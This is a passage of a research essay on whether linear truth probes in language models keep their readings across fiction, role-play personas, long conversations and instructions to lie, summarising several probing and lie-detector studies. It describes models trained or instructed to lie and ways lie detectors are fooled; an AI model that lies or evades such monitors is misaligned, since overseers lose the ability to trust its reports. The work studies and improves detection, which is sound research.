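Lewis also explained what makes a prefixed claim true. Something is true in a story if it holds in the possible worlds that differ least from our own among those where someone tells the story as known fact. The wizard book may never mention Paris, but moving Paris out of France would add a needless difference from our world, so in the story Paris is in France. Most real-world facts are therefore true in a story without being stated. This is the same idea as the suggestion that a model might store a story as a small set of changes to its account of reality,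 though Lewis was analysing what is true in a story, not how anyone stores it.

The penalty for changing a reading between framings is weaker than it looks because many real-world facts stay true in a story. Suppose there are 100 questions, each asked plainly and after a story that changes the answers to two of them. Truth in the framing always reads 0 or 1 and has a CCS loss of zero, so its total loss is 2λ. World truth reads 0.9 for a true statement in the plain question and 0.7 after the story, and 0.1 and 0.3 for a false one. If the outputs in each pair sum to one, its total loss is 10 + 4λ, which is higher at every weight λ. If the story changed 20 answers instead, truth in the framing would have a loss of 20λ, and world truth would have the lower loss once λ exceeded 0.625. Adding questions whose answers the story doesn't change raises the loss for world truth but not for truth in the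 framing.

Lewis's second version of the analysis starts from what the community that produced the story believed about the world, rather than from the world as it is, so the community's shared mistakes can be true in the story. A tale from a people who thought the Earth was flat takes place on a flat Earth, even if nobody in it says so.

Stories can also contradict themselves, and truth in a story can then break the rules of logic. In *Postscripts to "Truth in Fiction"* (1983), Lewis discusses Dr Watson's war wound, which is in his shoulder in one passage of the Sherlock Holmes stories and in his leg in another. Lewis came to prefer the view that each statement is true in the stories, but that "Watson had wounds in both places" is not. A probe that follows the stories in this way breaks the rule that two true statements joined by "and" make a true one. The joined-statement test could detect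 such a probe, but only on stories that contain contradictions of this kind.

### A closed bridge in the news and in a novel

The natural reply to the objection about evidence is that a feature can respond to evidence without responding to pretence, so a probe's reading should change only when there is really something to learn. A news report gives us a reason to change our minds about the world, while a novel normally gives us only something to imagine. In the *Postscripts*, Lewis describes storytelling as a game in which the teller pretends to pass on information and the audience pretends to learn it.

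Without any context, a model should assign a low probability, say 0.05, to the statement that Tower Bridge in London is closed to traffic. The same statement can also follow a news report that the bridge closed this morning after an inspection, or the opening of a novel in which it has closed. In the table, the full penalty compares all three cases, while the restricted penalty compares only the case without context and the novel.

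| Feature | Plain | News report | Novel | Full penalty | Restricted penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World truth, responding to evidence | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 1.62λ | 0 |
| Truth in the framing | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1.62λ | 0.81λ |
| Prior belief, ignoring all context | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |

The full penalty can't tell the feature we want from truth in the framing, and it prefers a feature that ignores the news altogether. The CCS loss doesn't help, because every reading is equally far from 0 or 1. Restricting the penalty removes truth in the framing. In general, let $e_{i,f}$ be the evidence that framing $f$ provides about question $i$. The restricted penalty is

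$$\lambda\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\sum_{\substack{f<g\\ e_{i,f}=e_{i,g}}}\left(r_{i,f}-r_{i,g}\right)^2$$

Someone still has to decide which framings provide the same evidence. Even if they decide correctly, the restricted penalty can't distinguish world truth from the prior belief that ignores all context. Distinguishing them requires a further condition, that the reading should rise after a reliable report. In practice, readings that ignore all context may be rare, since Schouten and colleagues found no layer where a probe was accurate without responding to premises.

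Whether a text is classed as fiction or nonfiction does not always determine whether it is evidence. Lewis says fiction cannot replace nonfictional evidence, but he also says some authors and their readers have an understanding that the general facts in a novel will be accurate. If a careful novelist explains how Tower Bridge opens for ships, that is some evidence about how it really opens. The same page may provide no evidence about whether the bridge is closed today, so $e_{i,f}$ depends on the question as well as the framing. A news report may also be satire or a mistake.

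### What the reply assumes about the model

The reply works only if the model represents the difference between reporting and pretending, and if the truth feature depends on that difference. If the model represents only that the bridge is closed in the text, in the same way for the report and the novel, no feature has the readings 0.05, 0.95 and 0.05.

Falsehood alone cannot mark a text as fiction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives, as a first attempt at a definition, writing that misrepresents the world without intending to deceive. But if a novel says that Tower Bridge is closed, and the bridge happens to close on the day the novel comes out, the story is accurate on this point and still fiction. Lewis addresses this problem, which he credits to the philosopher Saul Kripke, by counting the storyteller's pretence of knowledge as part of the story. A model would likewise have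 to recognise how a text presents its claims, as well as judge whether they are true.

There is some reason to expect that training makes a model's truth feature depend on context. An encyclopaedia article on Tower Bridge may mention a closure that newspapers reported, but it won't list one from a novel among the events in the bridge's history. A model that distinguishes real closures from fictional ones can predict the article better. But a model could also learn to recognise novels, and use this to predict their style, without any change to its truth feature.

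The results on premises leave room for doubt about that last step. Every premise in the study was a plain assertion outside any story, so the experiments don't test pretence directly. But they show that a probe's readings can respond to text that deserves no weight. Random letters changed the readings, and a premise explicitly called incorrect still made the hypotheses it supported look likely. In a novel, the sign that the text is fiction is usually weaker than the word "incorrect" and may be many pages back. Instruction training may add to the problem. In the later layers of the instruction-trained OLMo, readings depended more on whether the text called a premise correct or incorrect, and Schouten and colleagues suggest that such training makes a model more likely to treat earlier assertions as true.

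Pretence can also be nested. Lewis discusses a song in which the singer plays Ugly Dave, an old stockman who boasts that he is the best at everything. Dave is lying in the song, so he is the best only within his lies. Lewis admits that he cannot explain how pretending to be someone who pretends differs from pretending that the boasts are true. A chat model that plays a con man is also pretending to be someone who pretends. To answer a question about the real world, it has to discount both the con man's lies and the story in which he tells them. Testing whether models do this requires measuring their activations while they play the part.

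## Whether models keep track of real-world truth while playing a role

An invariance penalty can find real-world truth only if some feature keeps nearly the same reading of a statement when the model begins to speak as someone who disagrees with it. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) looked for such a feature by using labelled probes on the activations of models speaking as historical figures. Using labels avoids the separate question of whether a label-free search would find the feature.

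### Darwin and the aether

Fictional wizards are hard to use in this test because nobody can say exactly what they believe. With a historical figure, the test can use claims that people of the time accepted but science has since rejected. Darwin in 1882 would have agreed that a luminiferous aether carries light but denied that the Sun orbits the Earth. Both claims are false, so while the model plays Darwin, a probe for world truth should classify both as false, but a probe for what Darwin would say should separate them.

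The researchers built 15 personas, including Darwin, Marie Curie, Thucydides, Richard Nixon and a generic Victorian spiritualist. Each persona had 120 false statements it would believe and 120 false statements on similar topics that it would reject. The researchers induced the personas in four ways:

- a system prompt describing the character;
- up to 32 questions and answers giving biographical details, placed in the prompt as examples;
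- fine-tuning on answers written in character;
- Open Character Training, a heavier procedure designed to instil a lasting character.

The comparison models had emergent misalignment, which occurs when fine-tuning on narrow harmful data, such as bad medical advice, makes a model behave badly in unrelated areas.

The researchers trained the truth probes on plain true and false statements, without a persona or chat formatting. They used Llama 3.3 70B as the main model and repeated the work on Qwen 3 8B. Llama spoke as the persona in every test response under the system prompt and in 98% of them after fine-tuning, so if the probe readings didn't change in those cases, it wasn't because the model had failed to play the role. With examples in the prompt, it spoke as the persona in only about 50% of responses.

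### How far the readings moved

Raw probe scores have no natural unit, so Sturgeon and colleagues also report them on a calibrated scale. If $m_F$ and $m_T$ are the average scores of ordinary false and true statements, a statement with score $s$ gets

$$z = \frac{s - m_F}{m_T - m_F}$$

On this scale, an ordinary falsehood is at 0 and an ordinary truth is at 1. The researchers also tested whether the model would stand by its claims when the user replied that many experts disagree. The model fine-tuned to play Darwin, for example, stayed in role but gave up its claim that the aether exists, saying that he was no physicist. The table shows the results for Llama.

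| Training | Shift of falsehoods towards "true" | Defends falsehoods it should endorse | Defends falsehoods the persona would reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona fine-tuning | +0.05 | 14% | 0.5% |
| Character training | +0.124 | 62% | 13.5% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | about half | does not apply |

Even the largest shift leaves the falsehoods much closer to other falsehoods than to truths. The fine-tuned personas defended true claims 65% of the time, so they did not give in to every challenge. On Qwen, the defense rate for falsehoods the persona believed was 17% after fine-tuning and 42% after character training.

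The three shifts are less comparable than they look. The figure for character training comes from layer 30 and measures movement relative to the matched falsehoods that the persona would reject. The figure for emergent misalignment comes from layer 56 and averages the two categories of statement that moved most, denial of historical atrocities and praise for those responsible. The average across all 13 categories is only about 0.11. When the researchers retrained the probe on each altered model and read layer 56, the relative movement was +0.201 for character training and −0.029 for fine-tuning.

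The methods rank differently on the behavioural tests than on the probes. Character-trained models defended their falsehoods at least as often as misaligned ones, even though their probe scores shifted less. A model that plays a stubborn character well will defend the character's claims whatever it represents internally, so defence under challenge is weak evidence of belief on its own. Within the fine-tuned personas, however, the rate of defence rose with the probe score, from about 7% for statements one standard deviation below the average to 27% for those one standard deviation above it.

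### A small shift in nearly every persona

The study reports "little representational change" from prompting and fine-tuning, but also that both made the persona's falsehoods look truer than the matched ones in all 15 personas. The second result concerns what the researchers call the protection gap. Let $\Delta_{\text{believed}}$ be the change in average probe score, from no persona to persona, for falsehoods the persona would believe, and $\Delta_{\text{rejected}}$ the same change for falsehoods it would reject. The gap is

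$$G = \Delta_{\text{believed}} - \Delta_{\text{rejected}}$$

For Llama at layer 56, the published gaps are between 0.46 and 0.93 in raw probe units. On the calibrated scale, a gap of 0.93 would mean that the persona's falsehoods had moved almost all the way to "true" relative to the matched falsehoods. For character training, the researchers report the original probe's gap as both 0.56 raw and about 0.04 calibrated. If the two figures describe the same measurement, an ordinary falsehood and an ordinary truth are about 14 raw units apart, and the other gaps can be converted too.

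| Method | Gap, raw units | Gap as a share of the false-to-true distance | Personas with a positive gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 0.86 | about 0.06 | 15 of 15 |
| Examples in the prompt | 0.46 | about 0.03 | 15 of 15 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.93 | about 0.07 | 15 of 15 |
| Character training | 0.56 | about 0.04 | 14 of 15 |

The two findings are compatible because "15 of 15" counts how often the effect went in the same direction, and a shift of 6% can go in the same direction every time.

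The gap can be positive even when the falsehoods the persona believes move towards "false". At layer 30, the system prompt lowered the scores of every kind of statement, including modern truths. Falsehoods the persona believed fell by 0.91 raw units and those it rejected fell by 1.88, which gives a gap of 0.97.

### What an invariance penalty would make of the shifts

The penalty depends on how far a persona moves a statement's reading from its value without the persona. The number of personas that move the reading in the same direction doesn't matter. A drop that the persona causes equally in both answers of a contrast pair would not count toward the penalty.

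Treating the calibrated score as the probe's reading gives a rough estimate of the penalty. A persona that moves a falsehood by 0.05 adds $0.05^2\lambda = 0.0025\lambda$ to the loss, and the 0.124 shift from character training adds about $0.015\lambda$. A feature for "what Darwin would say" should move from 0 to 1 on a claim about the aether, which adds $\lambda$, or 400 times as much as the 0.05 shift. For prompted and fine-tuned personas, training with the penalty should therefore easily favor the truth probe's direction over that of a feature that follows the persona.

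This is good evidence that a stable truth signal exists. But Darwin's answers to most questions would match Llama's, so historical figures are a fairly mild test. Personas that deny facts wholesale are a harder test, and some conversations can reverse a probe's factuality readings.

Emergent misalignment is different because it changes the model's weights. The penalty compares framings within one model, so if a misaligned model represents atrocity denial as closer to true in a plain question, a story and a role-play alike, the readings agree and there is no penalty. A small penalty therefore does not establish that training has left intact what the model represents as true.

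Such training also changes where the truth direction lies. For Llama at layer 56, the cosine between the directions before and after emergent misalignment was 0.58, or an angle of about 55 degrees. Character training rotated the direction further, to a cosine of 0.40, while fine-tuning on a persona rotated it less, to 0.82. When the researchers kept the original probe, the misaligned model's shift for atrocity denial grew from 0.29 to 0.48, so the shift did not come only from fitting a new probe. Anyone using the penalty would still have to refit the probe after such training.

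Fine-tuning can also tie a false belief to one persona. *To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?* describes a model trained on documents stating that Qwen3 believes a false claim. The model acted on the claim only when the system prompt called it Qwen3. Its default belief under that prompt would then differ from what the same weights produce under other prompts. An invariance penalty could exclude a feature for this belief if the framings included one in which the model is not Qwen3.

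### Truth, plausibility and what people once believed

Sturgeon and colleagues warn that their probes may track how likely or coherent a statement sounds. Darwin's false beliefs are plausible, since educated people held them. A historical prompt might therefore make them sound more likely without changing whether the model represents them as true.

One of the study's controls strengthens this worry. When the examples in Llama's prompt gave biographical details of the other personas, the gap at layer 30 was still 0.67, compared with 0.88 for details of the right persona, so most of the gap appeared without the right persona. Neutral encyclopaedia facts gave a gap of about 0.35. On Qwen, only the matching biography produced a positive gap, so the effect was more specific to the persona than on Llama.

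The researchers also trained a separate probe to tell the falsehoods a persona would believe from those it would reject. It was right 95% of the time, and its direction was almost exactly perpendicular to the truth direction (cosine −0.003). This is evidence that the truth probe was not detecting the persona's opinions. However, a label-free search could find a different feature instead of truth, such as whether people in 1882 would have believed a claim. That depends on the claim and need not change when the model stops playing Darwin. If the model represents this feature in every framing, the penalty will not rule it out, for the same reason that it does not rule out common belief.

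The choice of layer also matters. On Llama, the probe trained on plain text still worked in chat format at layer 56, with an AUROC of 0.92, but fell to chance at layers 24 to 30. The layer-30 figures therefore deserve less weight. The facts-first hypothesis suggests looking for a stable reading in the middle layers, which is where this probe failed when only the format changed. Applying a penalty to plain and chat text together might find another direction that works in both, but nobody has shown that one exists.

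### Instructions to lie

Roles can also require deliberate lying. In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) asked models to judge statements under honest, neutral or dishonest system prompts. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct correctly judged 97% of simple affirmative statements under the honest prompt and 10% under the dishonest one. True and false statements about cities still formed separate clusters in its activations under all three prompts. For more varied claims, the two main directions of variation in the activations did not separate true from false under any prompt.

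Long and colleagues conclude that the factual signal survives and that later layers change the answer. But they trained a separate probe for each prompt to predict the answer the model had been told to give. When a model lies reliably, that answer is the opposite of the truth, so a probe can be accurate even if the direction for "true" has changed sign. The result therefore shows that true and false statements remain distinguishable under each prompt, but not that one probe would give the same reading under all three, as the invariance penalty requires.

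### Why a truth direction would form at all

A text predictor gets no reward for marking statements as true, so a stable truth direction needs an explanation. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, propose that true statements tend to cluster together, as do false ones. A model that detects one falsehood can then predict the next claim better.

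They study this with texts of four parts, $x\,y\,x'\,y'$, such as "capital of France, Paris, Churchill's nationality, British". With probability $\rho$, both answers are correct. Otherwise both are random. A model that ignores the first answer can do no better than give the correct second answer a probability of about $\rho$ every time. A model that checks the first answer can be confident after a correct one and spread its bets after a wrong one. When there are many possible answers, checking saves on average

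$$H_2(\rho) = -\rho\log_2\rho - (1-\rho)\log_2(1-\rho)$$

bits per text. The saving is 1 bit when half the texts are true and 0.08 bits when 99% are.

In a one-layer network with simplified inputs, Ravfogel and colleagues could follow the check step by step:

1. The network looks up the answer it has stored for the subject and adds it to its activations.
2. It subtracts the answer that actually appears in the text.
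3. If the two match, they largely cancel, which leaves a shorter list of activations than a mismatch would.
4. A normalisation step rescales every list to the same length. This enlarges whatever else a short list contains, including the prediction of the next answer, so the network becomes more confident after a true statement.

A linear probe can separate true from false only after the last step. In a version where all the weights could change, the network memorised its facts within about 1,000 training batches, while the truth direction appeared after about 7,500. The direction appeared even when 99.9% of the texts were true, but not when all of them were.

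The evidence that real text has this structure is weaker. In a collection of news articles, annotators marked 2.1% of event mentions as certainly false. Two mentions from the same article were both marked false about twice as often as chance would predict. However, these labels record whether a text presents an event as having happened, so an accurate report that nobody was injured can contain a "false" event. The clustering may therefore partly reflect articles with many denials.

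### Llama after false sentences

Ravfogel and colleagues also tested Llama 3 8B on sentences about which languages people speak. After two false sentences, the model assigned the correct answer in the next one a probability 4.55 times lower than after true ones. They then took the average activation for true sentences, subtracted the average for false ones, and added three times this difference to the model's activations at layer 11. This tended to raise the probability of the correct answer, even after false sentences.

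A probe can read the direction, and moving activations along it also changes what the model predicts. In the toy network, the direction carries information about earlier statements forward to later ones, so a probe placed after a long false passage may partly measure how reliable the passage has been, as well as whether the latest claim is true. This is a problem for the invariance condition only if the effect differs between the two answers of a contrast pair.

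### What this predicts for consistent fiction

The false answers in these experiments were random, or at least unrelated to one another, whereas a good story is wrong about the world in a consistent way. A reader who finds one random falsehood should doubt everything that follows. But if a stone rises in a wizard story, the reader should still expect Paris to be in France and should confidently expect spells to work again on the next page. A single signal for "this text is unreliable" gives poor predictions about both Paris and the spells.

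The account therefore suggests that fiction should produce two features. The first compares the text with stored facts, and it should still register a mismatch when a spell lifts a stone, because the story doesn't change the facts stored in the weights. The penalty relies on this stable reading. The second represents the rules of the story, which is also useful to the model. The co-occurrence argument gives no reason to expect the first feature to be more prominent.

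*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) provides some evidence that models learn consistent falsehoods about as readily as truths. Krestnikov trained small models on mathematics problems that each appeared with one correct and one wrong solution. He then measured the probability given to the correct solution as a share of the total for it and every wrong solution the error generator could produce. A model that copied the training frequencies would score 50%. A model with 86 million parameters scored 59% when the errors were random, but 49% when they all followed one false rule. Other models were trained on a mixture of real Wikipedia paragraphs and copies with consistent swaps, such as "Japan" for every "France", and preferred the real version in 46 to 49% of pairs. One exception in the mathematics experiments was a false rule that corrupted only the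 first multiplication in each problem, for which the correct solution's share was 56%.

Krestnikov examined models' outputs and did not look for truth directions. His texts also contained no signs of which version was real, whereas novels usually contain many. Still, his results make it unlikely that training discards a story's rules merely because they are false, since a model can learn a consistent story as readily as fact.

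Even the stable feature may give the wrong answer for famous fiction. In the toy network, "true" means the answer that appears most often with a subject in the training data. Most texts that mention Frodo and the One Ring agree that he carried it, so the comparison finds a match. This would explain why Ying and colleagues' probes transferred so easily between well-known fiction and empirical facts. The comparison also finds a match for a misconception that training texts repeat more often than they correct, so the lookup could produce the common-belief feature that the penalty cannot exclude.

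## Whether a probe trained across framings holds in new ones

Two studies from 2026 come closest to testing the invariance condition. Each trains a probe on plain facts and on questions that follow an instruction to answer falsely, so the probe has to recognise a true answer in both settings. Each then tests the probe in framings outside its training data. In one study some of the readings reverse, and in the other nearly all of them hold. Both studies use labels, so even complete success would show only that a suitable direction exists, not that a label-free search can find it.

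### Opposite day

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight chat model from Google. They assembled yes-or-no questions about general facts, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, and gave the model each question with both answers in turn. They recorded the activations at the word "Yes" or "No", so the probe reads a true and a false answer to every question, whichever one the model would have chosen. They summarised the readings as

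$$\text{margin} = \sum_i \left[\phi(q_i, a_i^{\text{true}}) - \phi(q_i, a_i^{\text{false}})\right]$$

where $\phi$ is the probe's score before the sigmoid. The margin is positive when true answers score higher overall and negative when false answers do. As in CCS, whatever a framing adds equally to both answers cancels.

The first framing tested was a short scripted chat. The user announces that it is opposite day and asks for the opposite of every real answer. The model's scripted reply follows this rule by denying that it is opposite day. In two further exchanges, its replies state that the Fortune 500 companies are in Antarctica and that the Earth is about a million times larger than the Sun.

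Before this chat, a probe trained on plain questions separated true from false answers cleanly. It did much worse after the announcement, and after the two examples it scored false answers higher than true ones. A probe for ethical and unethical answers reversed in the same way. Both kinds of probe also reversed on another model, Qwen3 14B.

The likely reason is that the plain questions never distinguished a true answer from the answer an assistant is supposed to give. Jayabahu's game has the same ambiguity. A model should tell an ally the truth about a secret bit and tell a rival the opposite, so the true bit and the prescribed answer always match in ally examples and always differ in rival examples. If a probe trained only on ally examples scores an AUROC of $a$ for truth on rival examples, it must therefore score $1-a$ for the prescribed answer. On a Gemma-2-9B model trained to lie to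 rivals, such a probe scored 0.006 for truth at the last layer. A probe trained on both kinds of example scored 1.000 on the same activations, but it also had about twice as many training examples, so the added framing may not account for the whole gain.

Lampinen and colleagues used the same remedy. They retrained their probe on the general questions, both plain and after the opposite-day chat, and labelled the true answer as true in both cases. This rules out a feature that tracks the answer the model is supposed to give, but not one that tracks what is true within the framing. The opposite-day chat can't separate truth within the framing from actual truth, because it only asks the model to say that sound crosses a vacuum and doesn't set up a world in which it does.

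### Two conversations

The researchers then placed two conversations before the questions. In one, taken from earlier published work, a chatbot discusses its own consciousness. In the other, written by a language model, the chatbot explains the spiritual power of chakras and ends by describing itself as a god. Gemma wrote neither conversation. After each one, the researchers tested general facts and questions about the conversation's topic, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (qualia are subjective experiences).

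The retrained probe's readings of general facts stayed roughly the same throughout both conversations, but its readings of the topic questions reversed, so that by the end false answers scored higher than true ones. The model's own answers followed a similar pattern. The table shows the percentage of questions the model answered correctly in each context.

| Questions | No context | Opposite day | Consciousness conversation | Chakras conversation |
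|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0 | 11.8 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| The model's identity | 90.0 | 26.7 | 86.7 | 63.3 |
| Consciousness | 86.4 | 45.5 | 36.4 | not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8 | not tested | not tested | 0 |

We would expect this of a probe for truth in the framing, which agrees with world truth except where the conversation makes its own claims. The probe is also of little practical use here, because it was wrong on the same topics as the model's answers.

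Retraining made little difference to these results. The original probe, trained on plain questions alone, had also held on general facts and reversed on the topic questions. Training on opposite day, which changes the required answer to every question, did not carry over to the chakras conversation, which changes only a few answers.

An invariance penalty would miss the same failure if someone added the chakras conversation as a training framing but used only general questions. The readings of those questions barely change, so the penalty would be close to zero and the probe would seem to pass. A topic question that reads 1 in plain form and 0 in the conversation would add $\lambda$ to the loss, but only if it were in the training set.

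### The reading follows the speaker

It made little difference that Gemma hadn't written the conversations. When the researchers had the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself, keeping as close as possible to the original user's messages, the topic readings reversed again.

The clearest link to role-play comes from a scripted argument in which Gemma alternates between two copies of a language model, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it. After a few exchanges, the readings shifted back and forth as the speaker changed. A single added exchange could also undo part of a reversal. At the end of the chakras conversation, the user told the model that it was under evaluation and asked it to report any problems with its answers, and the scripted reply criticised them. The topic readings then moved part of the way back towards the true answers. The margin on general facts unexpectedly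 shrank, although the model still answered 94.8% of them correctly.

Lampinen and colleagues take this as evidence that the model is role-playing a position and that its stored knowledge hasn't changed. That is plausible, since a lasting change in knowledge should not reverse with each message. If they are right, the model still stores the original fact while it role-plays the believer, and the probe is tracking something else. A different direction might be stable, but training on plain questions and opposite day was not enough to find one.

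The change of reading also affects attempts to steer the model. In a separate experiment, the researchers found a direction in the activations just before the answer that pushed Gemma towards "yes" when they added it. After the chakras conversation, adding the same direction pushed Gemma towards "no" on the chakras questions. After the consciousness conversation, it had roughly its usual effect, so testing it only there would have missed the reversal.

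### Explicit fiction

Stories changed the readings much less than conversations did. In this experiment, the user asks for a science-fiction story, the model replies with a scripted one, and the researchers then ask about the story's subject. A story about a civilisation inside the Sun barely changed the readings. A story in which a language model called Gemma becomes conscious changed them somewhat more, but far less than the conversation about consciousness did.

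This is encouraging for the original proposal, which puts statements into stories, because text that presents itself as fiction seems to leave the probe's readings of the world mostly intact. It also suggests that the model distinguishes pretence from assertion. The restricted penalty needs that distinction to exempt real evidence while still covering novels.

But the questions came after the story ended, as new requests from the user. Someone who finishes a novel and is then asked whether anybody lives in the Sun will normally answer about the real Sun. The experiment therefore tests whether a story affects later plain questions, not whether a probe keeps its reading of "spells can lift objects" in a passage where a wizard is lifting one. It also used only two stories, and the one that gave the model a role caused the larger change.

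### Layers and model sizes

Lampinen and colleagues did not find the range of layers that the facts-first hypothesis predicts, where topic questions still have their true readings before later layers adjust them to the role. General facts became reliably readable at about layers 24 to 26, roughly a third of the way through the network. By then the topic readings had already reversed, and they changed little in later layers.

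Jayabahu's results look more like facts first. In four cases where the ally-trained probe ended up reversed, it had ranked rival examples perfectly at some earlier layer. However, the prompt in that game states the secret bit, so an early layer may only be copying it. When the model had to work out the bit by comparing two numbers, a probe trained on both contexts was at chance through layer 16 and reached 1.000 only later. In a repeat of that test, the ally-trained probe fell below chance late in the network without scoring above 0.551 at any layer tested. The earlier success may therefore be better evidence of how easily a model retains a word from its prompt than of when it works out a fact.

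The 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 changed in the same way as the larger one, but less strongly, and the 4-billion-parameter version hardly changed on the topic questions. The researchers could not tell whether this is because of model size or because the smallest model makes less use of a long context. In either case, a stable probe on a small model is weak evidence that the same method will work on a large one.

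### CCS in the same conversations

Lampinen and colleagues also ran CCS at the middle layer of Gemma 3, using the same training and test questions. The training questions mixed plain and opposite-day versions, so this was close to the combined loss with $\lambda = 0$. They trained 100 probes and kept the 70 that correctly classified at least 90% of held-out general questions without a preceding conversation. This selection used labels, so the results favor CCS more than a fully label-free test would.

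After a long conversation, many of even these 70 probes did worse than chance on general facts, which the labelled probe still classified correctly. On questions about consciousness and chakras, the 70 probes were usually better than chance without a conversation and near or below chance after one.

The failure on general facts matters more for the label-free proposal than the reversal on the topic questions. It shows that CCS can find directions that seem to track truth in a short prompt but stop doing so in a longer one, while training with labels on the same questions finds a more robust direction. An invariance penalty could help if long conversations are among the training framings. It would raise the loss of a probe that classifies "sound travels through a vacuum" as false in an empty context and true after a long conversation about chakras. The experiment shows a need for such a penalty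 but didn't include one, so whether it works is still untested.

### Fifteen personas that deny facts

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* replaces conversations with one-line descriptions of a character, such as "You are a staunch flat-earther." Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B each answered 1,486 questions twice, once as the ordinary assistant and once in character, for a total of 8,916 responses.

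Five of the 15 characters, including an astrologer and a conspiracy theorist, represent views that people hold today. Five are historical, such as a medieval physician and a chemist who believes that burning releases phlogiston. The other five come from fiction, among them a wizard from the Harry Potter books, a Star Trek citizen and a Party member from Orwell's *1984*.

Another language model drafted the questions and refined the system prompts, which could describe the character but not state its beliefs about the facts in question. The researchers kept a question only if all three models gave the true answer as the assistant and clearly contradicted it in character. One researcher checked the retained questions and answers by hand.

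A probe should read out the model's default belief. To establish that belief, the researchers sampled five answers to each question under the assistant prompt and dropped questions on which the assistant disagreed with the facts. The test therefore covers only questions the model answers correctly when it isn't asked to play a role, and it can't show whether a probe would track real-world truth where the assistant is mistaken.

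### Why both answers need the same persona prompt

When each answer is paired with the prompt that produced it, a probe can score perfectly just by detecting the character. The study's second version removes this shortcut by placing both the true and the false answer after the character's prompt, as if the model had given both in response to it.

This also reverses two other clues: how predictable an answer is and whether it follows the instructions. In the original version, the true answer was usually the more predictable one under its own prompt, in 83.1% of pairs on average for Llama. Under the flat-earther's prompt, "the Earth is flat" is both the more predictable reply and the one that follows the instructions. A probe that detects either clue will now favour the false answer.

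The change hurt one earlier method, which asks the model "Did you lie?" after each answer and reads the activations at its reply. On Llama, its AUROC fell from 0.901 to 0.328, so it now tended to rank the character's falsehoods above the truth. It scored 0.991 when the researchers put both answers under the assistant prompt instead. The method seems to detect whether an answer is a lie for whoever is supposed to be speaking, and a flat-earther who calls the Earth round would be lying. The control also shows that the unfamiliar placement of answers did not cause the drop, because one of the two answers is out of place in either version.

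### The new probe and three further tests

The new probe is trained on simple facts about city locations, translations and chemical symbols, both as ordinary statements and with "not" added. The distinctive part of its training data is a set of questions in which the system prompt demands the wrong answer, such as "No" when the user asks whether oxygen has the symbol O. Both "Yes" and "No" appear as answers to that question, and "Yes" is still labelled true, even though all three models give the demanded answer more than 99% of the two answers' combined probability. The probe therefore has to learn something other than likelihood or obedience.

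The study tests separately for three things that a probe may confuse with truth:

- **Likelihood.** A quiz awards points for wrong answers, and after a series of rounds in which the assistant has nearly always answered wrongly, the model expects another wrong answer.
- **The character's belief.** The prompt says that Nora privately thinks 7 × 6 is 13, but leaves the model free to answer either way.
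- **Compliance.** The prompt demands square brackets, and the correct sum appears in round brackets while a wrong sum appears in square ones.

The table gives AUROCs on Llama for the new probe and five of the nine earlier ones.

| What the probe learned from | Separate prompts | Same persona prompt | Likelihood | Character's belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain facts | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
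| Plain facts in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Honest and dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| True and false replies to one prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The table omits the most useful comparison for the invariance condition. The new probe had an AUROC of 0.978 with both answers under the assistant prompt and 0.976 with both under the conspiracy theorist's prompt, so it ranks true answers above false ones about equally well in either framing. AUROC compares answers across the whole set, so equal scores do not guarantee the same reading for each question. But a probe that followed the characters' views would have scored close to 0 under the conspiracy theorist's prompt.

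The perfect scores on likelihood and compliance are limited evidence that the probe holds in new framings, because the researchers designed the training data to separate truth from both. The result for Nora is better evidence, because the training data never mentions anyone's beliefs.

The instructed wrong answers also explain only part of the results on Llama. The probe for plain facts reads the last word of a statement. When the researchers moved the reading to the marker that ends the assistant's turn, its score under the persona prompt rose from 0.607 to 0.898. Adding the instructed wrong answers raised the score of a chat-format version from 0.885 to 0.975. On this model, then, the reading position affected the persona test more than training across framings did. The gain from the new probe was larger on the Gemma models, where the chat-format probe scored 0.668 and 0.215 under the persona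 prompt and the new probe scored 0.900 and 0.988.

On personas, a probe trained on true and false replies to the same prompt nearly matched the new probe on Llama, scoring 0.901, and slightly beat it on Gemma 3, scoring 0.934. Contrast pairs also share their context, which is encouraging for label-free methods. However, a probe built from a single contrast pair on the question "Are you a helpful AI?" scored only 0.325 on Llama and 0.116 on Gemma 3, so shared context alone does not ensure a good score.

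Passing the three tests doesn't guarantee success either. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored at least 0.990 on all three but only 0.171 when true and false answers shared a persona prompt. The probe must have relied on some other misleading cue, and the researchers expect that more such cues remain to be found.

### Fictional characters are the hardest

In all three models, the new probe scored lowest on a fictional character, both with separate prompts and with a shared one. The table averages the published scores under the shared persona prompt by type of character and also lists the wizard's score.

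| Model | People today | Historical | Fictional | Wizard alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.987 | 0.990 | 0.951 | 0.892 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.919 | 0.927 | 0.853 | 0.693 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.999 | 0.987 | 0.976 | 0.979 |

On Gemma 3, the probe separated true from false answers almost perfectly for a medieval physician (AUROC 0.976) and an astrologer (0.999), but its score for a well-known fictional wizard (0.693) was fairly close to chance. An AUROC of 0.693 means that the probe ranks a randomly chosen true answer above a randomly chosen false one only 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

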